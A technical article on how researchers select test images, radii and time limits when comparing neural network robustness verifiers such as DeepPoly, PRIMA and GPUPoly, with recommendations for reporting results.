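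Some pairs of verifiers can be ranked without an experiment. kPoly, the successor to DeepPoly from ETH Zurich, does its extra work only on images where DeepPoly has failed, so it can't prove fewer images than DeepPoly, and n₂₁ in the formula is zero. Singh and colleagues note that another pair, DeepZ and Fast-Lin, have the same precision on feedforward ReLU networks, so test images can only show which of them is faster.

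When the winner is certain, the experiment measures only the size of the gain, which can vary widely. On the first 1,000 images, kPoly proved 282 more than DeepPoly on a normally trained MNIST network, 25 more on a ConvBig network with DiffAI training, and 2 more on a residual CIFAR-10 network. The gain of 25 easily passes the paired test but is under 3% of that network's candidates. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019), the paper that introduced kPoly, called the gain on ConvBig marginal. It also criticised the paper for using mainly networks that weren't robust, which made the gain hard to judge.

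Using more images doesn't make a comparison fair if the choice of networks favours one verifier. Müller and colleagues compared GPUPoly with the less precise CR-IBP on all 10,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.3. On their ConvBig network, GPUPoly verified 8,809 images and CR-IBP verified 5,312. On a network trained with CR-IBP, GPUPoly verified 9,338 and CR-IBP verified 9,332. Both comparisons are accurate, but they give very different impressions of how much GPUPoly's extra precision helps.

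The choice of images can also change how large a verifier's improvement over earlier ones appears. The early MNIST images seem somewhat harder to prove robust than the later ones. If a new verifier mainly helps with borderline images, its lead is probably larger on the first 100 than on the full test set.

### Choosing the radius and the time limit

A fixed set of images also doesn't stop authors from choosing the other conditions after they have seen some results. The perturbation radius can decide which verifier wins. For the ConvBig network in the DeepPoly paper, the results were:

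| ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 43% |

DeepPoly leads by six points in the last row, but DeepZ leads by one point in the middle row, so which verifier looks better would depend on which row was published. The one-point difference may be a single image, but the ranking also reversed on a smaller DiffAI-trained network, where DeepZ verified slightly more images up to ε = 0.10 and DeepPoly led by 70% to 53% at ε = 0.12.

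Singh and colleagues published all these results, so readers can see how the ranking depends on ε. (They also wrote that DeepPoly was always more precise than its competitors on their benchmarks, but their own results include exceptions.) When a paper reports only one radius per network, readers can't tell whether the authors tried others first.

A rule for setting ε leaves less room for such choices. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a benchmark called OVAL21 that gives each image its own radius. Its creators run two searches, one of them for the largest radius at which a standard attack still fails, and set ε two thirds of the way from the smaller result to the larger. If the searches return 0.010 and 0.016, ε is 0.014. The rule avoids radii at which the problem is trivial, and researchers can apply it without knowing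 how a new verifier performs.

The rule can also depend on one of the verifiers under comparison. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) ran its baseline at 20 radii per image, and then in steps of 0.002 near the radius where the baseline's answer changed, until it reached a one-hour limit. This produces many hard problems on which to measure an improvement over that baseline. However, problems that one verifier can barely solve may be easy or too hard for another, so they are less suitable for ranking verifiers in general.

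For complete verifiers, the time limit matters as much as the radius. In König's experiments on MNIST ReLU networks, α,β-CROWN solved 2,247 problems with a limit of one hour each, and MN-BaB solved 2,103. But MN-BaB solved more problems quickly, so it would probably have come first with a short enough limit. Hardware can similarly affect the results of incomplete verifiers. ETH Zurich warns that results from RefineZono and RefinePoly vary with processor speed, because both stop an internal solver after a fixed time. PRIMA's results come from RefinePoly, so a new run on a faster machine might verify more images than the published count.

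### Tuning a verifier on the test images

Most verifiers also have their own settings. According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), many of the most successful verifiers combine several strategies, each with its own settings, and these choices can change performance significantly. The competition let teams tune their verifiers separately for each benchmark.

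PRIMA's settings differ between networks too. ETH Zurich's table lists a grouping parameter of 50 for some networks and 100 for others. The limit on how many neurons PRIMA encodes exactly ranges from 30 to 512 on the networks that use this option. *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification* points out that the developers of kPoly and PRIMA chose their grouping parameters empirically, and that these may not work as well on other problems. ETH Zurich doesn't state which images its researchers used to choose the settings. If they used the same 1,000 images as in the final results, the proof counts may slightly overstate how well PRIMA does on other images.

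The risk is greater with 100 images, because one or two proofs can decide between two settings. kPoly's developers tested their method of grouping neurons on the first 100 image regions for a small MNIST network. Their method led to 35 proofs and random groups led to 34, which is no evidence that their way of choosing groups helps. Handling every neuron separately led to only 20, so the benefit of grouping at all is much clearer.

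Readers can use Yadav and Bottou's correction for repeated comparisons to calculate how much tuning a result can withstand. If researchers make K comparisons, each must meet an error threshold of 5% divided by K. A lead of 12 to 0 has a probability of 1 in 4,096 under the coin-toss calculation, so it meets the threshold for up to 204 comparisons. A lead of 6 to 0 has a probability of 1 in 64, so it meets the threshold for up to three. The correction assumes the researchers listed all the comparisons in advance, but a published table doesn't show how many settings they tried.

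### Do rankings survive reuse?

There is good evidence that classifier rankings hold up well even after a test set has been reused for years. Classifiers had slightly higher error rates on the 50,000 unused MNIST test digits that Yadav and Bottou reconstructed than on the published 10,000, but their ranking was almost the same. Four strong models from a public MNIST challenge kept the same order, with error rates of 0.24%, 0.46%, 0.58% and 0.86% on the published digits and 0.32%, 0.56%, 0.69% and 0.97% on the reconstructed ones.

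One exception was the best size for a network with a single hidden layer, which changed from 700 units to 1,100. But networks of these sizes had performed about equally well on the old digits, and a paired test found no significant differences between them.

Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable rankings to pairing, which means comparing classifiers on the same images. In their example, one classifier makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 images and another makes 170. Only the first is wrong on 40 of the images, and only the second is wrong on 10. When the results are paired, the conclusion that the second is better still holds after 4,545 comparisons. The first classifier's individual error rate of 2%, however, has a margin of half a percentage point after only 50 comparisons, which is too wide to separate it from the second's 1.7%.

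None of the work cited here repeats this experiment with verifiers, which would mean ranking them on the first 100 images and again on images their developers had never used. The result for classifiers is encouraging, and verifiers may be even less likely to overfit to particular images, because they have far fewer settings to adjust than the thousands or millions of weights in a classifier.

But Yadav and Bottou's rankings came from 10,000 images, and two verifiers differ on far fewer images in a set of 100. Their new digits also came from the same collections as the old ones. They conclude that a change in the kind of data is much more dangerous than overusing a suitable test set. The first 100 MNIST images were all written by students, so they already differ in kind from the full test set.

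The annual competition's results are the closest thing to a repeated ranking. α,β-CROWN won the regular track in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), and placed first in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The order below first place was less stable. NeuralSAT scored 0 in the regular track in 2024, came second in 2025 and came fourth in 2026. The verifiers, their settings and the benchmarks all change from year to year, so these results don't show how well a ranking of unchanged verifiers would carry over to new images.

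The competition does suggest that a verifier can do well without being tuned to each benchmark. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning, and in 2026 it finished just ahead of NNV, whose team adapted its approach to each benchmark. The 2024 paper *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* reports a similar result for a verifier called VeriStable, which came first or tied for first on five of six benchmarks with two main settings kept fixed across all six. The developers could still have chosen those settings after looking at the benchmarks, but keeping them fixed left much less room to fit each one.

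### One name, several networks

All of this assumes that both verifiers ran on the same network. Readers who take percentages from different papers can't rely on that, even if the name, the training method and the radius match. Several papers report results for an MNIST network called ConvBig, trained with DiffAI, at ε = 0.3:

| Verifier and experiment | Images | Candidates | Proved | Verified share of candidates |
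|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly, original paper | First 100 | Not published | Not published | 43% |
| DeepPoly, rerun by kPoly's developers | First 1,000 | 929 | 711 | 76.5% |
| PRIMA | First 1,000 | 929 | 775 | 83.4% |
| GPUPoly | All 10,000 | 9,703 | 8,809 | 90.8% |

DeepPoly and GPUPoly have the same precision, so three of the four rows are effectively for the same method, yet their results range from 43% to 91%. Differences in how the papers count misclassified images can't explain this range, because all four percentages use candidates as the denominator.

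The two middle rows can be compared fairly because they use the same images and radius, and probably the same network, since their numbers of candidates are equal. PRIMA proved 64 more images than DeepPoly, a gain of seven percentage points. If DeepPoly's result were taken from the original paper instead, the gain would appear to be 40 points. Comparing PRIMA with GPUPoly would make PRIMA look seven points worse, even though it starts from the same analysis as GPUPoly and then refines it.

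PRIMA and GPUPoly ran on different networks, as the numbers of candidates show. PRIMA's network misclassified 71 of the first 1,000 images, while GPUPoly's would normally misclassify about 30.

The 43% probably comes from a third network. The low share of proofs already rules out GPUPoly's network, given the results on the first 500 images. On PRIMA's network, DeepPoly failed to prove 218 candidates in the first 1,000 images, or about 22 per hundred. A result of 43% means it failed on more than 50 in the first hundred, assuming the network classified most of them correctly. A change in DeepPoly's implementation or in the image preprocessing could also have contributed.

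The published network sizes don't resolve the confusion. Singh and colleagues list 34,688 hidden units for ConvBig, and Müller and colleagues list about 48,000. ETH Zurich's documentation for ERAN lists 48,064 units in its table of networks, but its basic example describes the DiffAI-trained ConvBig as having up to 35,000. The same page contains DeepPoly's 43% and PRIMA's 775 proofs, both under the name ConvBig. Anyone who wants to compare a new verifier with these results has to choose one network file and rerun the older verifiers on it.

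## What other ways of choosing images are in use?

The simplest alternative to the first 100 images is the whole test set. When that takes too long, researchers draw a sample from the whole set, or run a slow verifier only on the images that a fast one can't settle. Some also choose images or perturbation radii so that the problems are neither too easy nor too hard, which helps with comparing verifiers but makes it harder to measure robustness.

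### The full test set

Verifying all 10,000 images removes the chance variation of a small sample and any bias from the order of the file. For MNIST, it restores the even mix of digits written by students and employees. Müller and colleagues verified the full set for most of the networks in the GPUPoly paper, and the practice is common in research on certified training, including the 2026 paper by Kaulen and colleagues. It takes from minutes to weeks of computing per network.

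Verifying the full test set can also reveal differences that 100 images would miss. For a large convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier settled all but one image, showing that the network is not robust on between 2.73% and 2.74% of images. The best earlier upper bound was 4.45%. In a set of 100 images, that improvement would amount to one or two images.

Certified training methods often differ by this little. *CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) compares such methods in a single software library. One of its charts shows the certified error (100% minus the certified accuracy) of six methods on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The new errors are lower than those previously reported for all six methods, but the old and new results all lie at roughly 6% to 7%, so the best and worst differ by about one image in 100.

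Two results on the same 10,000 images aren't comparable if other conditions differ. Mao and colleagues point out that papers on certified training often use different training schedules and different verifiers, and don't tune their settings well enough. A group that uses a more precise verifier than another can get a higher certified accuracy even if its network isn't more robust.

### A random sample

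*SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, benchmarks about 20 verification methods on 100 images drawn uniformly at random from the test set. All the methods run on the same 100 images, so the comparison is paired, as it would be on the first 100.

With a time limit of 60 seconds per image and 14 CIFAR-10 networks, one method could take up to 23 hours on 100 images (14 × 100 × 60 seconds). On all 10,000 images, it could have taken up to 97 days. According to the survey, the whole comparison came to about two and a half months even with 100 images.

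*SoK* keeps misclassified images in the denominator and counts timeouts as failures. It also lists each network's accuracy on the unchanged images and under a PGD attack. For the smallest network with adversarial training, these figures are 33% and 22%. A complete verifier proved robustness for 19% and DeepPoly for 15%. All four percentages refer to the same 100 images, so they show that the complete verifier left at most three images undecided.

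A random sample of 100 still involves a lot of chance. For a certified accuracy of 19%, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points, so the accuracy on the full test set could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 27%. A random sample's advantage over the first 100 is that the standard error describes the whole sampling error. Using the first 100 MNIST images also adds a bias of unknown size, because students wrote all of them, whereas a random 100 would contain about 50 students' digits, give or take five.

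Random samples are harder to reuse than the first hundred images because other researchers need a list of the images or the code that selected them. Readers also can't tell whether someone drew several samples and kept the one with the best results. Reusing an earlier group's sample, as CROWN's developers did with Fast-Lin's images, avoids this problem.

### Every twentieth image

Researchers who work on randomized smoothing often use every twentieth image in the CIFAR-10 test file, which gives 500 images spread evenly over the file. Their method certifies images with high probability instead of certainty, based on the network's predictions for many noisy copies. Lyu and colleagues give the standard formula for the certified radius:

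radius = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, and p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. (This radius limits the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squares, and not the change to each pixel.)

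Good bounds on p₁ and p₂ require many noisy copies of each image. *SoK* uses 1,000 copies to choose the class and another 100,000 to certify it. The network therefore has to classify about 50 million copies for 500 images, or about a billion for the full test set. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which is much smaller than the sampling error of about two percentage points for 500 images.

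*SoK* also uses 500 images for most of its smoothing results, but draws them at random. On CIFAR-10 this should work about as well as taking every twentieth image, since the order of the file appears to be random. Taking every twentieth image, though, lets others find the same images without a list or a random number generator.

On MNIST, selecting images at regular intervals would work even better than a random draw. Taking every hundredth image, starting with the first, gives 51 digits written by students and 49 written by employees. Because the employees' digits are grouped by writer, the 49 would include about one digit from most of the 48 employees, while 49 employ
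 digits drawn at random would come from only about 31 of them.

Choosing images at regular intervals can badly skew the sample if the file has a repeating pattern. In the MNIST training file, digits written by students mostly alternate with digits written by employees, so taking every twentieth image may select only one group's digits. Nobody has reported such a pattern in the test file.

### How the Leiden study chose images

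König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) compared complete verifiers in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*. They took 79 networks from public repositories and sampled 100 images for each from the dataset used to train it, which gave 7,900 problems at each of nine perturbation radii. Even with this small sample and a limit of one hour per problem, the study took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

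Spreading the work over many networks made sense, because the ranking of the verifiers depended heavily on the networks. These are the results for the five verifiers that ran on ordinary processors, for networks with ReLUs at ε = 0.012:

| Verifier | MNIST problems solved, of 2,500 | CIFAR-10 problems solved, of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 400 |
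| Neurify | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 307 |

The verifier nnenum fell from a close second on MNIST to last on CIFAR-10, while Neurify rose from fourth to first. A study that ran all five verifiers on 10,000 images with one MNIST network would not have shown this change in ranking.

König and colleagues criticize researchers in the field for having no agreed way of evaluating verifiers and for usually testing on a few benchmarks, often made specifically for the new method. It is also often unclear why a paper compares its verifier with some older ones and not others. Several methods are therefore claimed to be the best though no one has compared them directly, and using the same 100 images in every paper does little to solve these problems.

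### New images for each competition

König and colleagues see the annual competition, VNN-COMP, as an improvement, partly because it covers more varied networks. Each *instance* in the competition consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. For image classifiers, an instance typically means one image at one radius. A benchmark is a set of related instances.

According to its website, the competition requires anyone who proposes a benchmark for 2026 to include "seed-based instance generation". A seed is a number that determines a random number generator's output. The proposer's program selects new instances when given a new seed and repeats an earlier selection when given the same seed again.

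*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that teams chose their verifiers' settings before the final test sets became public. Wooding (2026) announced a similar procedure for 2026 on behalf of the organisers in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*. Teams were to vote on benchmarks by 29 May and finalise their scripts by 30 June.

This makes it hard for a team to tune its verifier to particular images, which is always possible with the first 100. Teams can still tune to the networks, because they see the benchmarks in advance. The networks aren't chosen at random, since in 2025 a benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participating teams voted for it.

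The rules also limit the number of images, because the time limits of all instances in a benchmark can add up to at most six hours. This allows six instances of an hour each, or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. A benchmark with all 10,000 test images could allow only about two seconds per image.

The scores are useful for ranking verifiers but not for measuring how robust the networks are. A verifier gets 10 points for a proof or a counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, so it can get full marks on a network with no robustness. König and colleagues report that the 2022 image benchmarks consisted of random subsets without the misclassified images, so the score didn't reflect the network's mistakes on unperturbed images.

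New images each year also make it harder to compare results across years, since a verifier may do better because the problems were easier. The organisers publish the benchmarks and results, so a team can check this by running its new version on an old set.

### Choosing problems for their difficulty

Many randomly chosen problems don't help show which of several verifiers solves more, because either all the verifiers solve them or none do. In the Leiden study, the three verifiers that ran on graphics processors all solved 948 of the 2,500 MNIST problems for networks with ReLUs, and none solved another 192. They differed on the other 1,360, a little over half. The proportion on CIFAR-10 was about the same. All 1,048 CIFAR-10 problems that every verifier solved had counterexamples, so there was no problem on which all three proved robustness.

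The OVAL21 benchmark avoids much of this waste by giving each image its own radius, between the results of two searches. The searches take extra time for every image. More seriously, the share of images proved robust no longer measures robustness. If one network can withstand perturbations twice as large as another can, the rule gives it radii about twice as large, so a verifier might prove the same share of images robust for both.

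The radii themselves still contain information about robustness. Tjeng and colleagues describe a related measure, the *minimum adversarial distortion*, which is the distance from a test image to the nearest version that the network misclassifies. If a paper published this distance for every image, readers could calculate the network's robustness at any ε, because the network is robust at an image for every radius below that distance. Finding the exact distance is harder than checking one radius, though. One way is to run a complete verifier at several radii, halving the remaining range each time.

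Choosing images by their difficulty has the same effect as adjusting the radii. It makes comparing verifiers more efficient, but the resulting percentages depend mostly on how the images were chosen.

### Running a cheap verifier first

A cascade can produce a result for all 10,000 test images while running a slow verifier on only some of them. A fast incomplete verifier goes first, and an attack then searches for counterexamples among the images it couldn't prove robust. Proofs and counterexamples are both final, so only the images that are still undecided need the slow verifier. Tjeng and colleagues suggest using complete verifiers this way, on the images where both attacks and incomplete verifiers fail.

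The example below starts from GPUPoly's real results for the MNIST network 6×500 at ε = 8/255. The last two rows are invented.

| Step | Images tested | Outcome | Images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the classification | 10,000 | 156 misclassified | 9,844 |
| GPUPoly | 9,844 | 7,291 proved | 2,553 |
| Attack | 2,553 | 900 refuted | 1,653 |
| Complete verifier | 1,653 | 700 proved, 300 refuted | 653 |

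The certified accuracy rises from 72.9% to 79.9%. If the complete verifier has a limit of five minutes per image, the last step takes at most 138 hours, compared with up to 820 hours for running it on all 9,844 candidates. The actual difference would be smaller, because a complete verifier usually finishes easy images long before the limit.

If 138 hours is still too long, the researchers can sample at the last step only. Suppose they run the complete verifier on a random 200 of the 1,653 remaining images, which takes at most 17 hours, and it proves 84 of them. At that rate of 42%, it would probably prove about 694 of the 1,653. The estimated certified accuracy is then (7,291 + 694) ÷ 10,000, or again 79.9%, with a standard error of 0.5 points. If they instead ran it on 200 random images from the whole test set, the standard error would be 2.8 points, more than five times as large. Sampling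 at the last step is more precise because the fast steps have already given exact results for most of the test set.

Several verifiers, including kPoly, work this way internally. In the 2025 competition, the verifier NNV first searched for counterexamples, then tried a loose approximation, then a tighter one, and finally exact analysis.

Tjeng and colleagues, who verify the full test set, apply the same principle to single ReLUs. Their verifier first calculates quick interval bounds for each ReLU, then calculates slower, tighter ones only if the quick bounds don't show that the ReLU is stable. On one MNIST network, this reduced the average time per image from 7.8 to 3.5 seconds.

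Skipping the first verifier can also lose proofs, because a complete verifier with a time limit may miss some that a different verifier finds. On the MNIST network with semidefinite certified training, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues left 1,645 test images undecided after 20 minutes each. An incomplete verifier from the developers of that training method had already proved 372 of them robust. Running it first would have saved 124 hours of search and left 1,273 images undecided.

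A cascade is therefore a good way to measure a network's robustness, but its final count combines the proofs from all its verifiers. A paper that uses a cascade to compare verifiers has to report the proofs from each step separately.

### What a paper has to state

Other researchers can reuse a result only if they can find the same images and know what happened to them. A paper therefore needs to state at least:

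- the index of each image in the original file, and whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1
- the rule for selecting the images, including any filter
- how many images the network classified correctly
- how many of those the verifier proved robust, how many it or an attack refuted with a counterexample, and how many remained undecided

The seed for a random sample is a poor substitute for a list of the image indices, because the same seed can produce different images in another programming language or software library. Readers also need to know how the images were chosen, because a list of 100 scattered indices could be a random sample or a selection of difficult images, and only the random sample supports an estimate for the full test set.

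The last three of the four counts should add up to the first, which gives readers a simple check.

Publishing the outcome for each image, in a file with one line per image, is even better. Readers can then make paired comparisons with a new verifier and calculate what König and colleagues call the marginal contribution, the number of problems that only one verifier in a group solves. On the MNIST networks in the table above, Neurify solved fewer than half as many problems as VeriNet but had the largest marginal contribution of the five verifiers. König also notes that even leading verifiers sometimes give different answers to the same problem, which is easy to miss in totals.

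The following example uses a residual CIFAR-10 network that Tjeng and colleagues verified. They published percentages, which correspond to these counts for 10,000 images:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network | LPd-RES, certified training, 107,496 ReLUs |
| Images | CIFAR-10 test file, indices 0 to 9,999 |
| Selection rule | All images |
| Perturbation radius | 8/255 |
| Verifier | Complete, limit of 20 minutes for the main search |
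| Correctly classified | 2,707 |
| Proved robust | 2,240 |
| Refuted | 436 |
| Undecided | 31 |

The certified accuracy is 22.4%, and 82.7% of the candidates were verified. Because only 31 images are undecided, the network is robust on between 22.4% and 22.7% of the test images. The PGD attack refuted 359 candidates, and the complete verifier found counterexamples for another 77.

A real entry should also link to the exact network file, because different networks can have the same name. For a paper that follows the convention, the indices would be 0 to 99 and the selection rule would be "start of the file".
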